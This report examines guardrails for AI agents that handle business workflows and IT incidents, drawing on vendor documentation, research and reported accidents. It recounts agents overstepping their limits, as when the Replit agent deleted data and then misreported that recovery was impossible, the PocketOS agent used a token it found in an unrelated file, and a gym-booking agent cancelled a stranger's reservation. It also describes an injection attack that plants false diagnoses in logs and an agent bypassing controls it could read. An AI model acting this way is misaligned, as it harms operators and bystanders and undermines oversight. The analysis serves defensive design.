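# Standard guardrails for AI agents that run workflows and respond to incidents

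## What are these agents, and what counts as a guardrail?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out through connected tools. The model by itself only produces text. The tools are ordinary software functions that, for example, read a server's logs, close a ticket or send an email. Companies now let agents work on the systems that run their business, and the limits they put on that work are called guardrails. Each vendor has built its own set, and vendors disagree on what the word covers. Security agencies and standards bodies have begun to write common rules. Whether one set of rules could fit all these products depends on how an agent works and which limits actually constrain it.

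### The loop

An agent turns text into action through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, with its arguments, in another system. The model writes the equivalent of "restart, service: checkout", and a program around the model passes the request on. The result comes back as more text, which the model reads before choosing again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, divides this cycle into four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, and update the state. The cycle repeats until the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget, or refuses to continue.

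People still set the conditions an agent starts with. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, lists these as a goal (such as "minimise downtime for this server"), triggers that start the agent, information about its surroundings, tools, and the privileges it has when using them.

Operations teams automated repairs long before AI agents existed. A script is a fixed list of commands, and a runbook is a list of steps for the engineer on call to follow. Both are written in advance, so a reviewer can check each step before it runs. An agent instead chooses its steps as it works. Microsoft presents this as the advantage of its Azure SRE Agent, which repairs systems in the company's cloud (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services up). The agent may respond to the same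 symptom with a restart one night and extra capacity another, depending on what its investigation finds. This flexibility also makes an agent hard to approve beforehand, because a reviewer can check only the set of actions it is able to take.

### Tickets and outages

A workflow agent carries out steps of a business process, such as handling tickets, bookings or purchase approvals. In Jira, a program for tracking work, a team can add an agent to a single item or mention it in a comment, as Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents* explains. The team can also attach the agent to a workflow transition, so that it starts whenever an item moves to a given stage. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents* describes agents that plan how to resolve a case and adjust the plan as the case develops. One group of agents in ServiceNow's *Agentic AI in Now Assist for ITSM* does the simple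 work of sorting new tickets into categories and linking them to known problems. In a training example from Salesforce, an employee reports in Slack that the company VPN has failed. The agent offers troubleshooting steps from the help articles and, when those do not work, opens a ticket.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that ServiceNow's newer agents complete whole processes without human intervention, in finance, legal and procurement as well as IT. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, records that agents on ServiceNow's platform can edit company data as well as answer questions about it.

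An incident-response agent investigates an outage or a security breach and sometimes repairs it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent). An alarm or a support ticket triggers it. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, it decides within seconds whether the alarm belongs to an investigation already under way, typically looking back 20 minutes, or needs a new one. It then compares metrics, logs and recent code changes, names a root cause and proposes a plan to fix it. The agent did nothing beyond this until 25 August 2026, when AWS's *What's new* announced "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that change anything are switched off by default. Azure SRE Agent can do more. Microsoft says it can run any command that an engineer can type into Azure's command line, except deletions and anything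 that touches the store of passwords and keys.

There is no sharp line between workflow agents and incident-response agents. Service desks may use "incident" for one employee's VPN problem or for an entire shop being offline. The two kinds of agent differ mostly in the damage they can do. A workflow agent can get a record, a payment or a message wrong, while an incident-response agent changes machines that everything else runs on, often when the people responsible are asleep.

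### A checkout that fails at 3 a.m.

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its software shortly before 3 a.m., and at 3 a.m. customers can no longer pay. An alert triggers the shop's agent, whose goal is to restore the checkout. The agent has five tools, which let it read logs, restart a service, roll back the release to the previous version, message customers, and delete a storage volume (the virtual disk that holds a system's data).

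The agent reads the alert and calls the log tool, which shows that payment errors began minutes after the release. Nobody has written down what it must do next, so it might roll back the release, try a restart first because that is less disruptive, or investigate further in case the fault lies with the company that processes the card payments.

| Tool | Harm if the agent misuses it | Can anyone undo it? |
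|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Passwords or customer data reach the model | Nothing has changed, but nobody can make the exposure not have happened |
| Restart a service | A short outage; some orders in progress fail | The service normally comes back by itself |
| Roll back the release | The old version cannot handle data that the new one wrote | Usually, by releasing the new version again |
| Message customers | Thousands of people act on false news about their payments | No; the shop can only send a correction |
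| Delete a storage volume | The order records are gone | Only from a backup, if there is a good one |

The sample approval request in Microsoft's documentation warns that the restart will cause about 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Rolling back is mostly safe. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* recommends procedures that return code to a known good state, but it also recognizes that some failed changes can't be rolled back.

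Ranking the actions in the table by harm or by reversibility gives the same order at the two ends but not in the middle. A bad rollback may well do the shop more harm than a bad message, but the message can't be taken back. Some vendors still let agents send messages without approval. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent asks a person before it restarts a service, but Microsoft notes that it sends emails and Teams posts without asking unless the customer adds a rule. The AWS FinOps Agent, a workflow agent for managing cloud costs, also posts to Slack channels without approval. This is tolerable when the readers are colleagues, but it would be a poor default for a tool that writes to every customer.

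The shop has given its agent a fifth tool, for deletion, that neither of the two big makers lets its own agent use. Azure SRE Agent returns an error and tells the user to delete manually. AWS's agent declines even when its permissions allow the deletion and an operator has approved it, according to documentation quoted in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026).

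### Where a limit has to sit

A guardrail is a limit or check on what an agent may do, applied while the agent runs and preferably enforced outside the model. Atlassian's *AI agent guardrails and safety in Jira* uses a stricter definition, which excludes any limit that the agent is merely trusted to respect.

Training does not count as a guardrail under this definition. A developer can train a model to be careful with destructive commands, which makes bad choices rarer but does not rule them out. The training also happens long before the shop's outage, and the shop cannot inspect the result.

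Instructions in the prompt, the text that the operator gives the model at the start, are easier to mistake for a guardrail. The prompt in Promptz's *AWS Operations Agent*, a ready-made configuration from a community library, states that all the model's actions are read-only, but the configuration also gives the model a general tool for operating AWS. Whether a change would go through depends on the credentials behind that tool, and the instruction works only as far as the model follows it. AWS's own agent runs code in a sandbox, a small isolated machine for each investigation, which is also read-only. AWS explained in July 2026 that calls from the sandbox go through a proxy that limits them to reading, so the limit applies even if the model loses track of its instructions.

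Companies that sell enforcement have an interest in criticizing prompts, but others share their view. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted generator of code and tells operators to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Prompts are still useful because they can carry judgement that no permission can express, such as "try a restart before a rollback if the shop is in the middle of a sale". Atlassian itself advises customers to tell agents when to pause and ask. But a prompt should not be the only control on what an agent can do to the storage volume.

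Text filters have a different job, which is to inspect what goes into the model or comes out of it and block passages that match some pattern, such as insults, card numbers or known attack phrases. A filter would be useful on the shop's messages to customers, but it would do little to protect the storage volume, because a request to delete one would not normally match such patterns. Atlassian leaves output filtering to the model's provider. It filters what its own agents read, but concedes that no such filter is complete.

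Vendors use the word "guardrail" for most of these controls. In AWS's documentation, it covers both a limit on the permissions a customer can give the agent and the operations the agent will not perform. AWS's *Document history* adds a "content safety guardrail" that customers can turn on or off, and the FinOps Agent's "behavioral guardrails" keep it on the subject of cloud bills. A buyer who compares two products on their guardrails may therefore be comparing permission limits with a content filter.

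A control outside the model may still be within the agent's reach. The program that runs the agent's loop, called the harness, can refuse a command before it runs. In August 2026, after a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production, Microsoft engineers wrote that they had first kept the harness, the credentials and the code the agent writes on a single machine. The agent could read the controls meant to govern it, and in one early test it bypassed them. The engineers have since moved the agent's code and tools into a separate virtual machine, where the agent can't reach the policy or the real credentials. They suggest checking whether the agent can inspect or alter a control, wherever the control appears in the system diagram.

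### Borrowed authority

Least privilege, the oldest idea here, means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. For an agent that investigates, AWS advises read-only permissions that are limited to the relevant services and name each action instead of using a wildcard that allows everything. Least privilege is difficult to apply because an agent's needs change. The shop's agent may need permission to roll back the checkout at 3 a.m. and no longer need it an hour later.

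Agents increasingly access systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol for connecting agents to tools. Azure SRE Agent and AWS Ops Agent both support it. An MCP server offers a system's functions to the agent in a standard form. AWS's server, for example, turns MCP requests into authenticated calls to AWS interfaces. This makes the server a convenient place for a check, but it also means that AWS receives text the model produced as a properly signed request.

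A model's output depends on what it reads, and attackers can write some of that text. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. Dehghantanha describes a coding agent that downloads a project whose description tells the AI to fetch and run a harmful file. The shop's agent is open to the same attack if its logs record what customers type into the delivery-notes box. Anyone who can place an order could then use the agent's log-reading tool, the mildest in the table, to give it instructions for using the other four.

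Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted agent that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they could not do themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchase-approval agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show what looks like a trusted agent's normal work, so the attack is detected late. The same problem can arise without a break-in. Microsoft engineers point out that when people of different rank share one agent, a junior user can use it to do things they lack permission to do directly. For example, if the shop's help desk staff can chat with the agent, they can, in effect, roll back releases.

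Delegation means passing limited authority from a person or agent to another agent, with a record of who passed what. The limits on that authority are easy to lose. For example, AWS said in July 2026 that when a customer-built agent on its platform has nearly filled its context window (the text it can process at once), it automatically hands over to a subagent with the same tools.

An uninstructed action is a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent, told to maximise uptime, that disables security updates because they cause reboots. The shop's agent might delete a volume to free space on a full disk.

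### Permissions, checks and escalation

The controls that vendors and standards writers propose fall into three families. One is permissions, which determine what the agent's credentials can reach. For example, the shop could let its agent read logs and restart or roll back the checkout, but leave the deletion tool unconnected.

Checks on tool calls evaluate each request as it arrives. Typically, every tool call must pass through a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools. The gateway sends a description of the request to a policy engine, which is software that applies written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". The shop's rules might allow a rollback to the previous version, deny one to anything older, and return "ask" if the release changed the database.

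"Ask" leads to escalation, in which the agent hands a decision to a person, who may approve, change or refuse the action. An agent's autonomy, meaning how long and how widely it acts without a person deciding the next step, depends largely on how rarely it escalates. Microsoft engineers warn that if every meaningful action needs approval, a human is still operating the system one click at a time.

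The families work independently, so one can stop what another lets through. Takayama, an engineer who tried AWS's directed actions within days of their release, removed a firewall rule from a test system and let the agent investigate. The agent's repair plan included adding a rule of that kind. The role Takayama had given the agent permitted this operation, but the agent could not carry it out because it was not on AWS's own list of supported actions. In a second test, with a missing network route, the operation was on the list, and the agent restored the connection after Takayama pressed Approve.

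## What has gone wrong when agents could change live systems?

The best-documented accidents involve coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. Documented accidents hardly ever involve the service-desk and outage products that ServiceNow, Microsoft and AWS sell. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (Digital Applied, 2026), a consultancy's guide to agent permissions, reports finding no comparably sourced accident with an agent that handles invoices or tickets. The coding cases still matter for those products because the coding agents had access to the same kinds of systems as the shop's agent, including databases and storage volumes.

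Most accounts of these incidents come from people with a stake in them, such as a founder who lost data or a vendor defending a product. Some details come only from the agent itself, which is an even less reliable source.

### A code freeze on Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for business software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent builds apps from plain-language requests. He had spent nine days having the agent build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. The database was also on Replit, and the agent could write to it.

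Lemkin then told the agent to stop making changes. Fortune (2025) describes a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out any change to production, the live system people use. The agent also had a standing instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reported, and Digital Applied counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

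When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked". It also told him, falsely, that a rollback was impossible. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, describes a rollback that returns a project, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. The blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

The agent was wrong about something easy to check, which is a good reason to doubt its account of why it deleted the data. A model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer, which may not describe what led to the command. Lemkin's complaint that the agent also fabricated reports and user records is more solid, since a person can compare a fake record with a real one.

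The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. A separate development database would have prevented the loss, because the agent could then have wiped only development data. Replit later added this separation and changed rollback, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

The AWS accident is the closest to the shop's night-time outage, because engineers had reportedly given the agent a fault to fix, but it is also the most disputed. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. One of the four said the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention",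 as quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Kiro then chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's summary of the same report in *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

The next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. It said no customer had inquired about the outage, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second event "entirely false". CRN reported that Amazon also said Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

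The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon says that a role was misconfigured. It calls the AI tool's involvement a coincidence but doesn't deny that the tool was in use when the service failed, and its statement doesn't mention the alleged deletion. It remains unclear whether an engineer with the same role would have deleted the environment. According to a blog post stored by the AI Incident Database, an engineer's change to production would typically need a colleague's approval, but Kiro's actions did not trigger that requirement. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which makes more sense if that review was missing in December.

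The authorisation prompt is weaker protection than it sounds. In Kiro's public documentation, quoted by Digital Applied, AWS describes the supervised mode as "a code review workflow, not a security control". The agent has the same capabilities with the mode on or off. Amazon's engineers may have used a different set-up, but such a prompt would not have made up for a badly configured role.

If Amazon's account is right, a correctly limited role would have prevented the outage. A second engineer's approval might also have prevented it if the newspaper's account is right. AWS never released its internal report on the cause, so outsiders can't tell which account is right or how engineers restored the service.

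### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS supplies software to car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reported that on 24 April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent's credentials didn't match what the system expected. It could have stopped and told someone, but it found an API token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file. The token was for Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume containing production data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

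Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* noted that Railway's interface carried out the deletion without a confirmation step. The deletion also removed the volume-level backups. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one call did all this in nine seconds, and he blamed two vendors for making it possible.

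The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that a full reconstruction was still expected to take weeks. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* confirms that the company eventually recovered the data, and advises caution about details the chatbot supplied.

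One of those details is the "confession" in Crane's title, in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions. The confession is no more reliable as an explanation of the agent's behaviour than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. But it indicates that PocketOS had written instructions in place, which did not prevent the deletion.

A token without permission to delete volumes would have prevented the accident. PocketOS had not realised that its token had this permission, and had left it where the agent could read it. Railway has since added a delay to deletions, which would have let PocketOS undo the same mistake before losing any data.

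The case shows that leaving the agent's deletion tool unconnected, the shop's simplest precaution, may not be enough. If the agent can read files and one of them holds a key to the storage system, the missing tool makes little difference. An agent may therefore be able to reach systems that its list of tools doesn't show.

Agents running newer models still cause such losses. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data.

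### A stranger's place on the waiting list

The agent in the Australian gym case removed only one record, but it belonged to someone unconnected to the agent or its user. Andrew Bird, a software developer, was running OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating agents, with Claude as the model. He asked the agent to book a popular class. It did, and found that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had cancelled the first person's reservation as a test, and that Bird was now third.

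Bird told the agent to undo the stranger's removal from the gym waiting list, but it couldn't. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking system checked a user's identity on requests to make a booking or join a waiting list, but not on requests to cancel. The agent could therefore remove anyone but couldn't add them back. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the list.

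Reports differ on the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent removed the stranger after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web, following the broadcaster ABC, puts the cancellation before the request. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Bird had asked for something no legitimate feature could deliver. If Roth is right, the agent took an illegitimate route to a goal it had been given. If the cancellation came first, the agent acted before Bird had even asked to move up. In both versions, nobody told the agent to remove another customer.

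The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. The agency advises people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly where the agents may affect other users.

The public story depends heavily on Bird's own account, and he has taken down his original blog post. The security firm Aikido provided better evidence that an agent would behave this way by recreating the situation with a simulated gym and invented customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, got round the booking limit in nine of ten runs. It cancelled another customer's reservation in two, so a similar agent does sometimes behave like the one in Bird's story.

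An ownership check on cancellations would have stopped the removal. The gym's software already had such checks on its other functions, but Bird could not add the missing one. He could only approve each change before the agent made it, or write better instructions. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now closes each prompt with a reminder that the agent should stick to what a normal customer could do, and should check first before doing anything it can't undo. This is easy to do and may well help, but Lemkin's agent also had similar instructions.

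### False evidence in the logs

None of these accidents involved an attacker. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested what harm an attacker could cause through incident-response agents like the shop's. AIOps stands for AI for IT operations.

The attacker in the experiment could use only the public website. Software often copies part of a failed request into its error log, so the researchers sent requests that were bound to fail and included in them a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair. The burst of errors also triggered the alert that led the agent to investigate, and by then the false explanation was already in the logs.

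Unlike ordinary prompt injection, this attack corrupts the agent's evidence without changing its task, so the agent keeps trying to fix the outage but picks the wrong fix.

The researchers used three applications from AIOpsLab, a public test bed for operations agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, on each application, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They also tested three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials.

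An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the one the attacker wanted. Another language model judged the match, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The 90% is therefore the rate of bad diagnoses. How many would lead to break-ins depends on what the agent is allowed to do next and whether an engineer reads the proposal first. An engineer might still miss the error, because the agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which made it look well researched.

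The attack worked in 97% of runs on the social network and 82% on the hotel site. The difference arose mostly because the hotel site's request records garbled much of the planted text. The attack worked in 96% of runs with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. Even the most resistant pairing of model and agent design, GPT-4.1 with Flash, accepted the false diagnosis in 82.2% of runs. Pasquini and colleagues tested no newer models, so these rates may be too high for the models that run agents today.

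Prompt-injection filters caught few of the planted diagnoses. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. The attack never worked when the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", though they tested this only on the most vulnerable set-up. The agent recognised more than half of those attempts as malicious. Models seem to have learned to treat text that gives them orders as suspicious, and a log entry that contains only an explanation doesn't look like an order.

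The proposed defence, AIOpsShield, cleans the logs before the agent reads them. During set-up, a scanner finds the log fields that outsiders can write to by submitting a harmless marker through the application's public inputs and checking where it appears. Once the agent is live, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12", while engineers can still read the original. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded.

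They also checked whether deleting the text made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. On 12 such tasks with no attacker, each run three times, it passed 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without. The loss is negligible, but the agent failed half the runs even without the defence.

The defence got its perfect score on a rerun of the same attacks, and the researchers did not let the attacker adapt to it. They acknowledge that it can miss fields the scan overlooks and log entries with no regular structure, and that it does not protect against a malicious tool. At the shop, the scan should find the delivery-notes box. If it didn't, the shop's rule against rolling back further than the previous version would still block most attempts to bring back an old, vulnerable release, whatever the agent believed about the outage. Of the three harmful repairs, agents were fooled into that one most often.

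### Four causes, often together

Few of these cases have a single cause. The contributing causes include too much access, limits stated only in words, misread goals and hostile input.

| Case | Too much access | Limit only in words | Misread goal | Hostile input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Could write to the live database | The freeze and the repeated warnings | No clear sign | None |
| AWS and Kiro | Misconfigured role, by Amazon's account | None reported | Possibly, if it rebuilt what it should have repaired | None |
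| PocketOS | Token that could delete volumes | Rules against destructive actions | No; it acted on the wrong system | None |
| Gym booking | Could cancel anyone's reservation | None reported | Moved the user up by removing someone else | None |
| Log experiment | Could run commands on the servers | Not tested | No; it pursued the right goal on false evidence | False diagnosis in the logs |

Every row has an entry in the access column, partly by definition, since an agent can't delete what it can't reach. Anyone can therefore blame access after any accident, as Amazon did. A more useful question is whether the agent could have done its job without the access it misused. The Replit agent could have, because it had no reason to write to the database during a freeze. The PocketOS agent did not need a production token for a job in staging, and a booking assistant does not need to be able to cancel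 other people's reservations.

Tighter permissions would have been an easy way to prevent the other three accidents. The AWS accident is harder to prevent this way, because an agent that repairs production has to be able to change it. The shop's agent also needs this access so it can restart or roll back the checkout at 3 a.m. Incident-response agents make such changes as part of their ordinary work, and choosing the wrong one does damage.

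The PocketOS case and the July case that Antipov describes also fit the four causes imperfectly. As far as anyone can tell, both agents were pursuing roughly the right goal but were mistaken about which system they were working on. Engineers make this mistake too. Separate credentials for test and live systems can prevent it even when the agent or engineer doesn't notice the difference.

### Accidents without a denominator

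These cases show that written limits sometimes fail, but not how often, because an instruction that an agent obeys leads to no accident or news story. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, which sells protection against this kind of harm, collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Nobody has published a matching count of the tasks that went well. Without one, we can't calculate how often agents fail, or test Amazon's suggestion that a person with the same access could as easily have caused the same outage.

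Experiments have a known number of trials, but their designers set them up to bring out a particular failure. Aikido's simulated gym already contained the security hole, and all 180 log trials included an attack. AI laboratories can also count their own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. A similar count for agents working in companies would be far more informative than another list of accidents.

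People also hear only about the accidents that get publicity. Crane's post about PocketOS had 4.5 million views, by ChatAI's count, and Lemkin already had an audience of software founders. The AWS outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Apparently no one has ever told the person whom Bird's agent removed from the waiting list. Accidents involving workflow agents may be missing from the record for a similar reason. A ticket closed by mistake or a booking changed without permission affects one person, who may never find out that an agent did it.

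## Why make guardrails uniform instead of designing them for each agent?

The accidents so far depended largely on what an agent could access and whether anyone had to approve its actions. AWS, Microsoft and Atlassian handle both differently in the agents they sell. Uniform guardrails could close some of the gaps, but "uniform" can mean anything from a shared glossary to a fixed spending limit, and some of these are much easier to justify than others.

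### Defaults in three products

A customer who changes as few settings as possible gets roughly this:

| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Rovo agents in Jira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Read-only, apart from opening tickets and support cases | None until the customer assigns resources | Whatever the agent's user can see and do |
| Approval of changes | A person approves every change | New incident plans run without approval | The team has to add an approval step |
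| Record | A journal of the agent's reasoning, and a log that names the approver | Each tool call with its inputs and outputs, and each approval | The ticket's history, sometimes under the user's name only |

AWS is the strictest about changes. Before its agent can make any, the customer has to register a second role for it and then turn on a setting. Takayama noticed that the role AWS supplies permits nearly everything except managing accounts and identities. But the agent only ever gets temporary credentials for the specific operation and resource that a person has approved. Since 2 December 2026, AWS has also documented longer repair plans, which a person runs one stage at a time and can roll back.

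Customers creating an Azure SRE Agent choose one of two permission levels, Reader or Privileged. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, even a Reader agent can make changes, by asking an administrator to lend it their permissions for a single operation. Whether a Privileged agent asks before making a change depends on its mode. As of June 2026, Microsoft called Review mode the default, but each incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a certain kind of alert, had its own setting. New plans started in Autonomous mode, even though Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

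Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* explains that a Rovo agent can do only what its user can do. By default, anyone in the organisation can create an agent, and everyone can use it. Administrators can restrict both, and Atlassian's *Manage agents in your organization* explains how they can also set an agent's access to apps and groups. Atlassian notes that teams must add human approval as a workflow step themselves.

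The products' logs differ too. AWS's agent keeps a journal of every reasoning step, which AWS says the agent cannot alter afterwards. Microsoft says Azure's logging is on from the start and covers nine types of event. Atlassian promises that every agent action appears in the ticket's history, tied to an accountable person. But *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue, the change history shows*, a request in Atlassian's public tracker, reports that the history names only the user, so nobody can tell the agent's edit from a manual one. The request dates from July 2026 or earlier, and Atlassian may have dealt with it since. In June, Atlassian (2026) began letting administrators filter the organisation's audit log for actions performed on behalf of someone else, which would help if the agent's edits carry that label.

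Under these defaults, AWS's agent would at most propose the rollback at the shop at 3 a.m. and wait for an engineer to wake up. A Privileged Azure agent with a new incident plan could roll back at once. The AWS arrangement protects the shop better against a wrong rollback, but the checkout stays down until the engineer answers. Neither company has published figures on which arrangement does less harm overall.

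### What developers build for themselves

Developers who build agents also choose very different limits. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for about an hour each. They came from different product teams, most often in customer support and IT, and all had worked on reducing the risks of an agent product. Each developer diagrammed one risk their team had tackled, with the causes and preventive controls on one side and the consequences and protective controls on the other. The researchers counted how many developers described each kind of control.

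| Control | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Predetermined steps, set responses or restricted output | 15 |
| Checks that the agent did the task correctly, often by another model | 14 |
| Ordinary software safeguards such as backups, monitoring and code review | 14 |
| Traces, notices or source references that users can see | 13 |
| Filtering of data on its way in or out | 11 |
| Access control for data and tools | 9 |
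| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 |
| A person who confirms, approves or revises actions | 7 |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 |
| Time or step limits | 3 |

These counts are probably too low. A developer whose diagram dealt with wrong answers had little reason to mention an approval step that guards against deletions, so some of the 28 products out of 35 whose developers didn't mention one may still require approval. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because Lee and colleagues recruited only people who already worked on risks, all at one large company. Developers elsewhere may well use fewer controls.

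The most common control in the table reduces the agent's autonomy. One developer's product became a "predefined workflow", which is close to the runbooks that agents were supposed to improve on. Twelve developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping the agent useful. Seventeen worried that their controls were unreliable, often because another language model did the checking.

A much larger survey suggests that companies are loosening their limits anyway. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports the answers of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 70% said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts a company that stopped approving password resets the same as one that stopped approving changes to production. About three in ten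 would let an agent change production or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The article's commentary comes from a vice-president at Illumio, which suggests that Illumio may have commissioned the survey. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another. One of the article's main points is that companies undervalue limits enforced from outside the agent, which is a good argument for buying such software. The survey figures are also self-reported, and nobody checked them.

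### Vocabulary

A standard for guardrails could define any or all of the vocabulary, technical interfaces, objectives, numerical thresholds and tests. Vocabulary is the easiest to standardize, and doing so would mostly help buyers, who currently can't tell from a product page what they are getting.

"Guardrail" itself is an example: Zorz counts instructions built into the AI as guardrails, and Atlassian's definition excludes them.

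A customer of Azure SRE Agent can write a rule that the agent must "ask" before it uses a certain tool, but the rule doesn't guarantee that a person will review the request. In Review mode the agent waits for a person, while in Autonomous mode the system approves the request automatically and nobody sees it first. Any user can also add a rule to a single conversation that lets the tool run without the agent asking. Even "deny" isn't final, because a custom check written by an administrator can override it, although Azure logs each override. Microsoft documents all this clearly, and there are good reasons for some of it, such as giving the engineer on call a way past a rule during an emergency. But Azure's "ask" doesn't give a buyer the same protection as AWS's approval of every change.

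A shared definition would have to specify whether an automatic approval counts as approval. Vendors would probably argue about this for a while, since some would have to describe their products less favorably. A definition can also give false comfort, because a product can satisfy the agreed meaning of "human approval" and still show the engineer a summary too vague to judge.

### Technical interfaces

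Interfaces are the formats in which systems pass each other requests, approvals and records. Many agents already share an interface for requests, the Model Context Protocol, but no common standard covers the limits on those requests. This gap matters most when one agent hands work to another.

Suppose the shop's agent has no permission to change customer orders, so it opens a Jira ticket asking for the failed ones to be cancelled. The ticket triggers an automation rule that starts a second agent. According to Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook*, an agent started this way uses the permissions of the account connected to the rule, no matter what triggered the rule. If that account belongs to a manager who can cancel orders, the second agent may do what the first could not. Both agents have stayed within their own limits, so neither vendor can prevent this alone.

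With a common format, the first agent could send its limits along with its request, and the second system could refuse to exceed them. A paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, warns of fragmentation if every vendor invents its own way of identifying agents. If something went wrong, a common format for records would also save an investigator at the shop from having to piece together the night's events from AWS's journal, Azure's event log and Jira's ticket history. One developer whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had this problem inside a single company, where several teams had built parts of one system of agents and it was hard to tell whose part had failed.

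The best argument against standardizing interfaces now is that the products are changing too fast. AWS didn't let its agent make changes until August 2026. In November it extended these actions to GitHub, ServiceNow and other companies' products, and in December it added the staged repair plans. A format that a committee agreed on in the spring might have had no field for approving a change. Companies would then have had to work around the standard or wait for its next version, and a bad format is hard to replace once everyone has built it into their software.

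This is a reason to keep the format small. All three products already record roughly who started the work and what changed, so a standard could require a few such fields and leave the rest optional. Every event in Azure's logs also has a trace identifier from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. Vendors could agree on an identifier like this without agreeing on how approvals should work.

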